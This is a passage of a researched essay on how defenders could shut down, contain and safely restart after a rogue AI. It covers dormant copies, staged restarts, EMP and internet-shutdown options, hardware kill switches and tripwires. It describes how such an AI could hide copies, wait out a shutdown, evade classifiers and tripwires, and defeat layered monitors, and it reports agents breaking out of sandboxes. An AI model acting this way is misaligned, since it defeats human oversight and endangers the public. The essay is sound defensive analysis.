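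Gruetzemacher also gives a hypothetical example in which an AI hides copies of itself on consumer devices beforehand and arranges for them to start again once people relax the restrictions. This would require a kind of long-term planning that agents did badly in METR's tests in early 2026.

A dormant copy can't run without an intact set of weights, hardware able to run the model, and a program or person to start it. Finding every file may be hopeless, since encrypted weights look much like other encrypted data. But responders can keep the most capable hardware switched off and refuse to run any program left over from before the shutdown.

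Gruetzemacher thinks the only nearly certain way to neutralise an adversarial AI is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the network and computing equipment altogether. He doubts that anyone would pay for this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. A cheaper option is to swap one restriction for another. For example, responders who had cut the power but not the networks could disconnect the networks before restoring power.

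### How long recovery from cyberattacks takes

After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, American agencies had to remove skilled intruders who might have been in their networks for months. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) tells the worst-affected agencies to complete these steps in a fixed order:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
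2. Reset, twice, the master account that vouches for everyone's logins.
3. Remove the malware that investigators have already found.
4. Compare the firmware on network equipment with fingerprints from the manufacturer, and reinstall it if possible.
5. Cancel any suspicious login devices.
6. Rebuild the computers that the intruder altered.
7. Take back control of the administrator accounts.
8. Change all the passwords and keys.
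9. Separate the cloud accounts from the local network and clean them up too.

The order makes sense because an intruder who still controls a machine can capture any new password typed into it. CISA also tells agencies to plan the work over separate communication channels. If agencies can't show that all the account activity was harmless, they should assume the intruder has the highest level of access.

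CISA expected agencies to be offline for three to five days. That estimate covers only the disconnection, and the guidance came out five months after the attack was discovered. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* also barred agencies from reconnecting affected machines until CISA told them to rebuild. In January 2021, CISA (2021) allowed agencies with no sign of further intrusion to install a newer version of the SolarWinds software, which the National Security Agency had examined.

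Full recovery can take much longer. After the NotPetya malware hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, according to its chairman. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Ireland's health service had the decryption key within a week of a ransomware attack in May 2021, but still needed about four months to restore nearly all its systems. Both could get help from suppliers and technicians whose own computers still worked. That help might not be available after a shutdown across a whole region.

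The malware wiped nearly every copy of the database that controlled Maersk's logins, but one survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline. An unpowered disk can preserve a clean copy for the defender as well as a dormant one for the AI, so it's worth keeping trusted backups disconnected.

Restoring a backup can reinfect a system. In 2023 Barracuda, which makes email-security devices, fixed a flaw that hackers had been exploiting for months, then told customers to replace the affected devices anyway. The security firm Mandiant found that the hackers had hidden malware in some devices' saved settings, so restoring an old backup could infect a new device. Reinfection can also come from outside the cleaned machines, as it did with the Emotet botnet in 2021.

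### Restarting in stages

Gruetzemacher suggests that machines should restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis after an incident, and that AI data centres may need a purpose-built one. He doesn't divide the restart into stages. The sequence below is one possibility, and it borrows from the SolarWinds recovery.

| Stage | What comes back | Evidence needed before the next stage | Who approves it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
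| 1 | A few computers that were offline throughout, used to check everything else | Separate teams rebuild the system software and get identical files | Technical agencies that don't run the affected sites |
| 2 | Computers without AI chips for hospitals, water and payments | Services work, and staff can account for all network traffic | The same agencies and each service's regulator |
| 3 | AI servers in safe mode, with no outside connection | Firmware matches the trusted release, and idle servers draw only idle power | Outside inspectors |
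| 4 | AI servers back in use, in growing batches and on short licences | No unexplained jobs or traffic in the previous batch | A quorum that can also reverse the decision |

Hospitals and water systems come back early because people need them most, and because their ordinary office computers are poorly suited to running a large model. The AI servers come back last because they are the most useful hardware for a surviving copy, so hospitals and water systems would need backup arrangements for any work that depends on AI.

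All these machines need a trusted image, a complete copy of the system software that responders believe is clean. It should date from before the AI could have altered it. But if nobody knows when the AI first got in, last month's backup may not be old enough, and a two-year-old one will lack important security fixes. Independent teams can also rebuild the software from its source code, provided someone has checked that code. Responders would then install the firmware from outside each server, because a compromised controller could falsely report that its firmware was clean.

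Checking old disks for dormant copies would be slow. Reading a 20-terabyte drive at 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours. With 100,000 drives and enough equipment to read 1,000 at once, the job would take about three months, and it might still miss encrypted weights. Staff could finish sooner by putting most drives in storage and reading only those with records people need. They could use isolated machines to copy documents and databases from these drives, leaving all programs behind.

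Batch size largely determines how long stage 4 takes. If responders start with 100 servers, watch each batch for three days and then double the size of the next, ten batches will bring back about 102,000 servers in a month. Fixed batches of 1,000 with the same three-day wait would take about ten months to restore 100,000. But with doubling, the last batch turns on half the servers at once, so a mistake there would do a lot of damage.

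It is difficult to know when to move on because a quiet period may be only weak evidence that no copy survived. Suppose responders think there is an even chance that a copy survived, and that any surviving copy has a 10 per cent chance of revealing itself each day. After 30 quiet days, the probability that one survived falls to about 4 per cent. But if the copy is waiting for normal service to return, the quiet days before then provide no evidence, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Close monitoring therefore has to continue well after the last batch restarts.

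OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a small example of a real restart. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. The company made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

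This exercise is reasonable evidence about whether new agents could escape, but it might not find something an earlier agent had left behind. OpenAI also approved its own restart. METR and the safety group Redwood Research, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

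### Global measures if ordinary denial fails

A staged restart helps little if the AI is still running on machines that responders can't reach. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

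| Measure | What has to be true for it to work | Collateral damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | The pulse damages enough shielded hardware; enough suitable weapons exist; the AI suffers more than people do; nuclear powers don't retaliate | Damage to power, communications and computing, and possibly nuclear war |
| Global internet shutdown | The government can quickly control the key organisations; the AI can't find other routes | Disruption to finance, public safety, industry and the military |
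| Specialised AI | It can break into the same machines as the rogue AI and compete with it; people can keep it under control | Less physical damage, but possibly a second AI that nobody controls |

The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse creates high voltages in wires, up to 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may have similar protection. A single detonation would produce a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the attack for a first strike. The pulse is also a poor way to destroy dormant copies, since long cables pick up most of the energy and an unplugged disk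 isn't connected to any.

The internet has no single off-switch. Vermeer considers the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, the most practical target. Nine of the twelve root operators, which maintain the system's top-level directory, are American organisations, and the other three are in allied countries. But other servers keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Controlling the largest network providers would have more effect, but most are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping it all. None of these steps would remove the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

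For the third option, Vermeer describes two kinds of program. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue system and delete it. To compete, the hunter might need as much freedom as its target, which could make it impossible to control. But Vermeer thinks a hardware advantage could make up for the limits people placed on the hunter, since it might have whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find hardware wherever it could.

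Gruetzemacher would rather use such programs for neutralisation, because they don't immediately cut an AI off from the infrastructure it needs. The hunter program would then run on the first AI servers to come back in stage 4, but it still couldn't delete a file from a disk that was switched off.

Vermeer considers specialised AI the most promising of the three, but highly speculative. He concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, even in combination, and recommends prevention and planning with other countries before a crisis. He calls his analysis preliminary. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed the study, accepts much of it in his own framework, so his support isn't an independent check. The case against electromagnetic pulse and an internet shutdown is still persuasive, because it rests mainly on physical limits and on how the internet works. There is much less evidence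 either way about whether specialised AI would work.

### Pressure to end the shutdown

A dormant copy loses nothing by waiting out a shutdown, but each day of the shutdown hurts the people who depend on the machines. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains, and that the damage would grow the longer it took to neutralise the AI. He writes that if the AI stayed quiet, it could be very tempting to restore everything.

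Ending a shutdown while some risk remains isn't always a mistake. Suppose the AI's return would cost $100 billion and each extra day of checks lowers the chance of it by one percentage point, so that each extra day is worth $1 billion. If the shutdown costs $200 million on the first day and the daily cost rises by 10 per cent a day as stocks run out, that cost passes $1 billion after about 17 days. On these figures, ending the shutdown then would be sensible.

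| Preparation | Days until another day of checks costs more than it's worth |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17 |
| Halve the cost of the first day | 24 |
| Halve the rate at which the daily cost rises | 33 |
| Both | 47 |

Slowing the growth of harm during a shutdown gives more time than reducing the harm at the start. Stocks of food, medicine and fuel are therefore especially useful, because they keep shortages from getting worse each day. Gruetzemacher puts food first because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although he says no state has acted on their work. He also mentions medical supplies and power, and is particularly concerned about cold countries that could lose their natural gas in winter.

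Officials may end a shutdown sooner than these figures suggest, because they can see the damage it causes but not the dormant copy it keeps from running. Political support may also be weak from the start. In September 2026, around the time of OpenAI's pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. OpenAI had stopped only its own work, and for only 11 days, whereas a government would have to keep other people's machines off, perhaps for months, with no sign that the AI still existed.

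Restoring services separately would relieve some of this pressure. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare containment measures that are rapid and flexible. If hospitals and payment systems can run without the AI data centres, officials can restore those services in days and leave the AI chips off for much longer. Operators have to separate the AI chips from the computers that run these services beforehand, because if both share a building, a power supply and a network, officials can only restore them together.

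## Which designs hold against an adversary that knows them

A rogue AI may know a lot about the systems people plan to use to stop it. The papers describing them are public and could be in its training data, and AI agents may have written some of the software. So defenders should ask whether each design would still work if the AI had read the plans.

Cryptographers have applied this test since 1883, when the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Security should depend only on the key's secrecy because a lost key is usually quick to replace, while replacing a whole design takes much longer, and could take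 years if it is built into the circuits of chips that customers have already bought.

### How the mechanisms compare

An expiring licence holds against an AI that has read the full design, because the AI still can't sign a licence without the private key. Random sampling of jobs also holds if inspectors draw the sample after the jobs have finished. Checking a chip's location by timing a signal relies on the chip's signing key and the speed of light, and publishing the method doesn't weaken either one.

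Classifiers that look for disguised workloads do worse. Rahman and Tajdari's detector became much less reliable once the evader had studied an earlier version.

A design can meet Kerckhoffs's principle and still fail, because an AI may be able to defeat it without learning any secret. An AI that controls the network can block a stop command even if the signing keys are safe, and a chip registry doesn't stop an AI that hijacks a registered chip. Each mechanism below relies on an assumption that can fail even if its secrets are safe.

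| Mechanism | Assumption | Countermeasure | What remains if the assumption fails | Readiness in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop command | The order reaches the chip | Block or delay it | Cutting the power on site | In use inside OpenAI; Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch |
| Expiring licence in firmware | The firmware enforces the limit | Exploit a firmware flaw | Cutting the power on site | Proposal |
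| Signed firmware | Only sound code gets a signature | Get a harmful change approved | Licence checks in the chip's circuits, if it has them | Signature checks on sale; public logs proposed |
| Quorum signing | Key holders fail independently | Exploit a flaw that several share | Replacing the keys, unless they are in the circuits | Proposal for AI chips |
| Embedded off-switches | A check controls every useful route through the chip | Use only unprotected routes | Cutting the power on site | No working prototype in April 2026 |
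| Tamper-proof enclosure | Sensors notice a break-in | Recruit people with laboratory tools | The cost of repeating the work on each chip | On sale for small security devices |
| Registry and location checks | A misused chip is unlisted or in the wrong place | Hijack or rent a listed chip | A record of whom to call | Partly in use |
| Workload classification | Rogue jobs look unusual | Imitate permitted jobs | Energy limits on the amount of hidden work | Laboratory tests and simulations |
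| Re-running random jobs | The list of jobs is complete | Run unlisted jobs | Traffic and power checks | Trusted clusters not yet built |
| Cross-border shutdown | Every host country acts | Move to a country that refuses | Less hardware for the AI | American–Chinese warning channel in development |
| Two-person rules | The two people have separate information | Deceive both in the same way | A physical check of the machine | Ready to use |

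Expiring licences hold up best, mainly because most ways of interfering with them leave the chip off. Petrie gives this reason for using them in his embedded design, since nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. His design would be stronger still if several independent parties had to sign each licence.

The mechanisms for finding a rogue AI are much weaker. Even with an excellent off-switch on every new chip, defenders might not know which chips to turn off.

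### Safeguards based on physical limits

Kerckhoffs was thinking of human enemies. In the RAND paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) ask what could work against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They base their proposal on limits that intelligence can't remove. Some calculations take too many steps to finish, some messages don't contain enough information for anyone to decode them, and an AI can't affect the physical world without some means of acting on it.

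Engineers would use these limits as the basic components of security systems. They would combine them into protocols, add working practices people can realistically follow, and state exactly what they assume the attacker can do.

A signing key shows how strong such a limit can be. If guessing the key means trying 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>), and each of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents could try a trillion a second, testing them all would take about 540 billion years. But this limit applies only to guessing, and a mathematical shortcut could get round it. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer might break the signature method in Petrie's main design, so he wants some of the checks on each chip to use methods that resist quantum attack.

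Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange messages that an AI called AIvan tries to read. Each time Vermeer and Heitzenrater assume a more capable AIvan, they add a defence. Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that it doesn't leak radio signals, and change to a cipher that resists quantum computers. Finally, in case AIvan discovers new physics, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. An intercepted message could then stand for any text of the same length, so extra computing power wouldn't help AIvan read it.

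Alice and Bob still have to share the pad safely, which gives AIvan a reason to target them instead of the cipher. The proposal is meant to push an AI towards such risky methods. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would make these methods even harder by requiring several people to agree or by giving each person only part of a secret.

Gruetzemacher extends the idea to robots that stop working unless they regularly receive signed permission, and to power systems with a manual shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass. He wants experts to list every condition necessary for people to regain control from a rogue AI. He expects this list to need continual revision and doesn't know which organisation could manage the work. He also insists that new infrastructure protection laws should plan for an AI attacker, because defences adequate against people may not be enough.

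Critics reply that a much more capable system would find attacks the designers didn't anticipate. A mathematical limit protects the cipher, but the AI can attack the device, the building or the staff. Human attackers have already done so. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that wasn't connected to the internet, and TEE.fail extracted keys from processors without breaking any cipher. The essay *Option control* examines the more pessimistic view that only a superintelligent agent could stop another from gaining a decisive advantage.

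Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their idea as a hypothesis to be tested, and would count it as useful if the defences delayed or exposed an AI, even without containing it perfectly. Fail-closed designs also help against attacks that nobody foresaw, since a chip with an expiring licence shuts off no matter how the AI cuts the chip's communications. Designers still have to anticipate every way of forging a licence or skipping the check, but that is a smaller problem than anticipating everything an AI might do.

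The replies are fairly persuasive for an AI somewhat better than today's, which would have to complete several difficult steps unnoticed. They are less persuasive about people, since AI systems have already beaten elite debaters at changing opinions, although in experiments with very little at stake. For an AI far beyond human ability, there is almost no evidence either way. There may also be too little time to build the defences, since Petrie and Aarne expect replacing the current generation of chips to take several years.

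### Layers that fail together

Suppose an AI has to get past three layers of defence, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. Now add a 5 per cent chance of a single cause that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator account. The chance that every layer fails becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1 per cent, which is 51 times as high.

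Adding more layers barely lowers the total failure rate. A fourth layer with the same 10 per cent failure rate would only cut it to about 5.0 per cent, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would cut it to 2.6 per cent. Defenders should therefore spend more effort on keeping the layers separate than on adding more.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring show that running the same monitor again mostly repeats its failures. According to Axios, the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Its average detection rate was therefore at least 23 per cent per run. If the runs had been independent, a monitor with that rate would have missed only about three of the 40 attacks in all ten runs (40 × 0.77<sup>10</sup>).

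Separate layers need different vendors, keys and people. The power meter shouldn't come from the company that makes the chip's firmware, and nobody should be able to log in to both with the same account. The staff who read the meter should be able to raise an alarm without going through the data centre's managers. Different brands don't guarantee independence, because two suppliers may use the same code. Several server makers, for example, buy their controller firmware from AMI.

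Using different vendors for different chips can make matters worse. Suppose each vendor's off-switch has a 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If one vendor makes every chip, a rogue AI has a 5 per cent chance of being able to use them all. If three vendors each supply a third, the chance that all the off-switches fail drops to about 0.01 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 14 per cent. An AI that needs only a few hundred chips would therefore benefit from there being three vendors. It's safer to put several different checks on every chip, so that the AI has to defeat all of them.

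The 0.1 per cent figure also assumes that the AI gets only one attempt. If it could keep trying without anyone noticing, it would eventually get past all three layers. Suppose half of its failed attempts raise an alarm that stops it. Its chance of getting past one layer before an alarm is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18 per cent, and its chance of getting past all three is 0.6 per cent. If only one failed attempt in 20 raises an alarm, the chance of getting past all three rises to 33 per cent. Each layer should therefore report the attacks it blocks.

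### Secrecy and publication

Publishing a design lets outsiders look for flaws before a crisis. It may also deter an AI, which can't take into account a defence it doesn't know about. But an AI can study the design too, which leaves it less to work out for itself. Publishing is usually still worthwhile for a chip, because its circuits will be in use for years and somebody will probably work out how they function anyway.

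Secrecy is easier to justify for tripwires, such as a fake password that raises an alarm when someone uses it. This tripwire works only until the AI learns which password is fake. The AI might find out from leaked documents, from internal messages that a company used as training data, or from the code, if an AI helped write it. One discovery could also make the tripwire useless against many agents at once, if they shared what they found, as the agents at OpenAI did in July 2026.

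A company can announce that it uses tripwires without revealing where they are. This keeps some of the deterrent effect, and the secret is small and easy to change, like a key. If a tripwire has a 10 per cent chance of leaking each month, there is a 28 per cent chance that it's still secret after a year (0.9<sup>12</sup>). If the company replaces it every month, the current one always has at least a 90 per cent chance of being secret, provided that one leak doesn't reveal how staff choose the next tripwire.

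Defenders shouldn't rely on tripwires to stop the AI, because when none go off, they can't tell whether the AI is absent or has learned to avoid the tripwires. Tripwires are more useful as an extra source of alarms alongside defences that would work without them.

### The case against building off-switches

David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, made the best-known objections to hardware kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025). He argues that such a switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control and a single point of failure for hackers to exploit, and he compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia's GPUs are in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so a malicious shutdown could endanger people who have nothing to do with AI research.

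His historical example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access damaged trust. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could evade that access and still use the encryption. The government had kept the encryption algorithm secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, so the episode is a good argument against secret designs. It also suggests that a determined user may defeat a built-in control, but it doesn't show that every such control must fail.

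An off-switch could also do harm by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A fault in a licensing service could stop AI chips on a similar scale. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite or on hand-carried storage devices. These precautions would make accidents less likely, though longer licences also help a rogue AI.

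Many of Reber's arguments apply to a secret switch that one party controls. A public licensing scheme with several independent signers avoids both the secrecy and the single controller, and it could cover data-centre AI chips without affecting scanners or cars. It would also fit his advice to use several safeguards, so that no single flaw can shut down a system. But the owner would still lose the final say over the chip, which is unavoidable if the switch has to work after an AI has taken over the owner's systems.

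Abuse by governments is harder to answer. A state that controlled the licences could withhold them from a rival country or a company it disliked, and call it a safety measure. Suspicion is already high. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that after the United States lifted its export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. Buyers who expected abuse might choose chips with no off-switch, adding to the hardware that a rogue AI could use freely.

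Requiring signatures from several countries prevents any one of them from issuing licences alone, but in a small group, requiring more signatures makes approvals harder to forge and easier to block. If eight of 15 countries had to sign, it would take eight to issue a licence improperly and eight to block one. This would protect against both kinds of abuse better than a small group could, but it would be slower and more complicated to run.

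Customers may also worry that the off-switch could leak their data. In Petrie's embedded design, each chip's requests for new licences contain about 10 kilobytes of random data, which somebody has to carry out even if the data centre has no outside connection. If 100,000 chips each sent that much twice a day, and a hidden flaw replaced all the random data with stolen information, a one-terabyte model would take about 500 days to leak, but a password could leak on the first day. Petrie makes it a security goal that the blocks can't leak data, alter calculations or stop legitimate work.

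The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported in December 2026 that Nvidia, after long resisting tighter rules, had since signalled openness to a different kind of control, government limits on exports. Under the Chip Security Act, chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that a prohibited user had obtained advanced chips. Slashdot's early summary, *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, noted that the bill also left room for remote kill switches later. Before manufacturers build the hardware, legislators who want kill switches should decide who can refuse a licence and how an owner can appeal.

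### What an adversarial test would have to include

In an adversarial test, attackers try to defeat the mechanism and adapt when an attempt fails. To meet Kerckhoffs's principle, they should have the full design and source code, but not the keys. They should include human experts and the most capable AI available, and they need weeks to prepare before the shutdown order, because a real rogue AI might have that long.

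The test should cover the whole chain, from the first alarm to the restart. A chip that obeys a valid order is of little use if the official who has to send it doesn't believe the alarm. The staff shouldn't know the date in advance, and at least one site should belong to another company, preferably in another country. Independent observers would record how long the shutdown took, how much computing power the attackers kept, and how many legitimate jobs stopped.

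Such a test could itself cause an escape, as the experiences of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 show. A harmless program could stand in for the rogue copy and report only whether it was still running. The AI attacker could work on an isolated model of the network, and people could carry out any steps that had to happen on real machines.

Published tests have covered parts of this question. David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic testing its monitoring against an adaptive human attacker, but he didn't test whether the company could shut down an AI running elsewhere. OpenAI had agents try to break out of its restricted environments before it resumed training, and judged the results itself. It also told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but those agents weren't trying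 to evade the new monitoring. RAND's exercise examined officials' decisions and didn't involve shutting down any machines.

Nobody could fully test embedded off-switches or flexHEG, which are both hardware designs, while neither had a working prototype. MuleSoft, which sells Agent Kill Switch, claims that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but the product blocks credentials and leaves the chips running.

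Even if 30 independent test shutdowns all worked, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 successes in a row, and a new AI model might then attack in a way that no earlier one had tried. Tests of the whole chain are therefore more useful for finding shared weaknesses than for certifying that a shutdown will work, and engineers would need to repeat them whenever the models or defences changed substantially.
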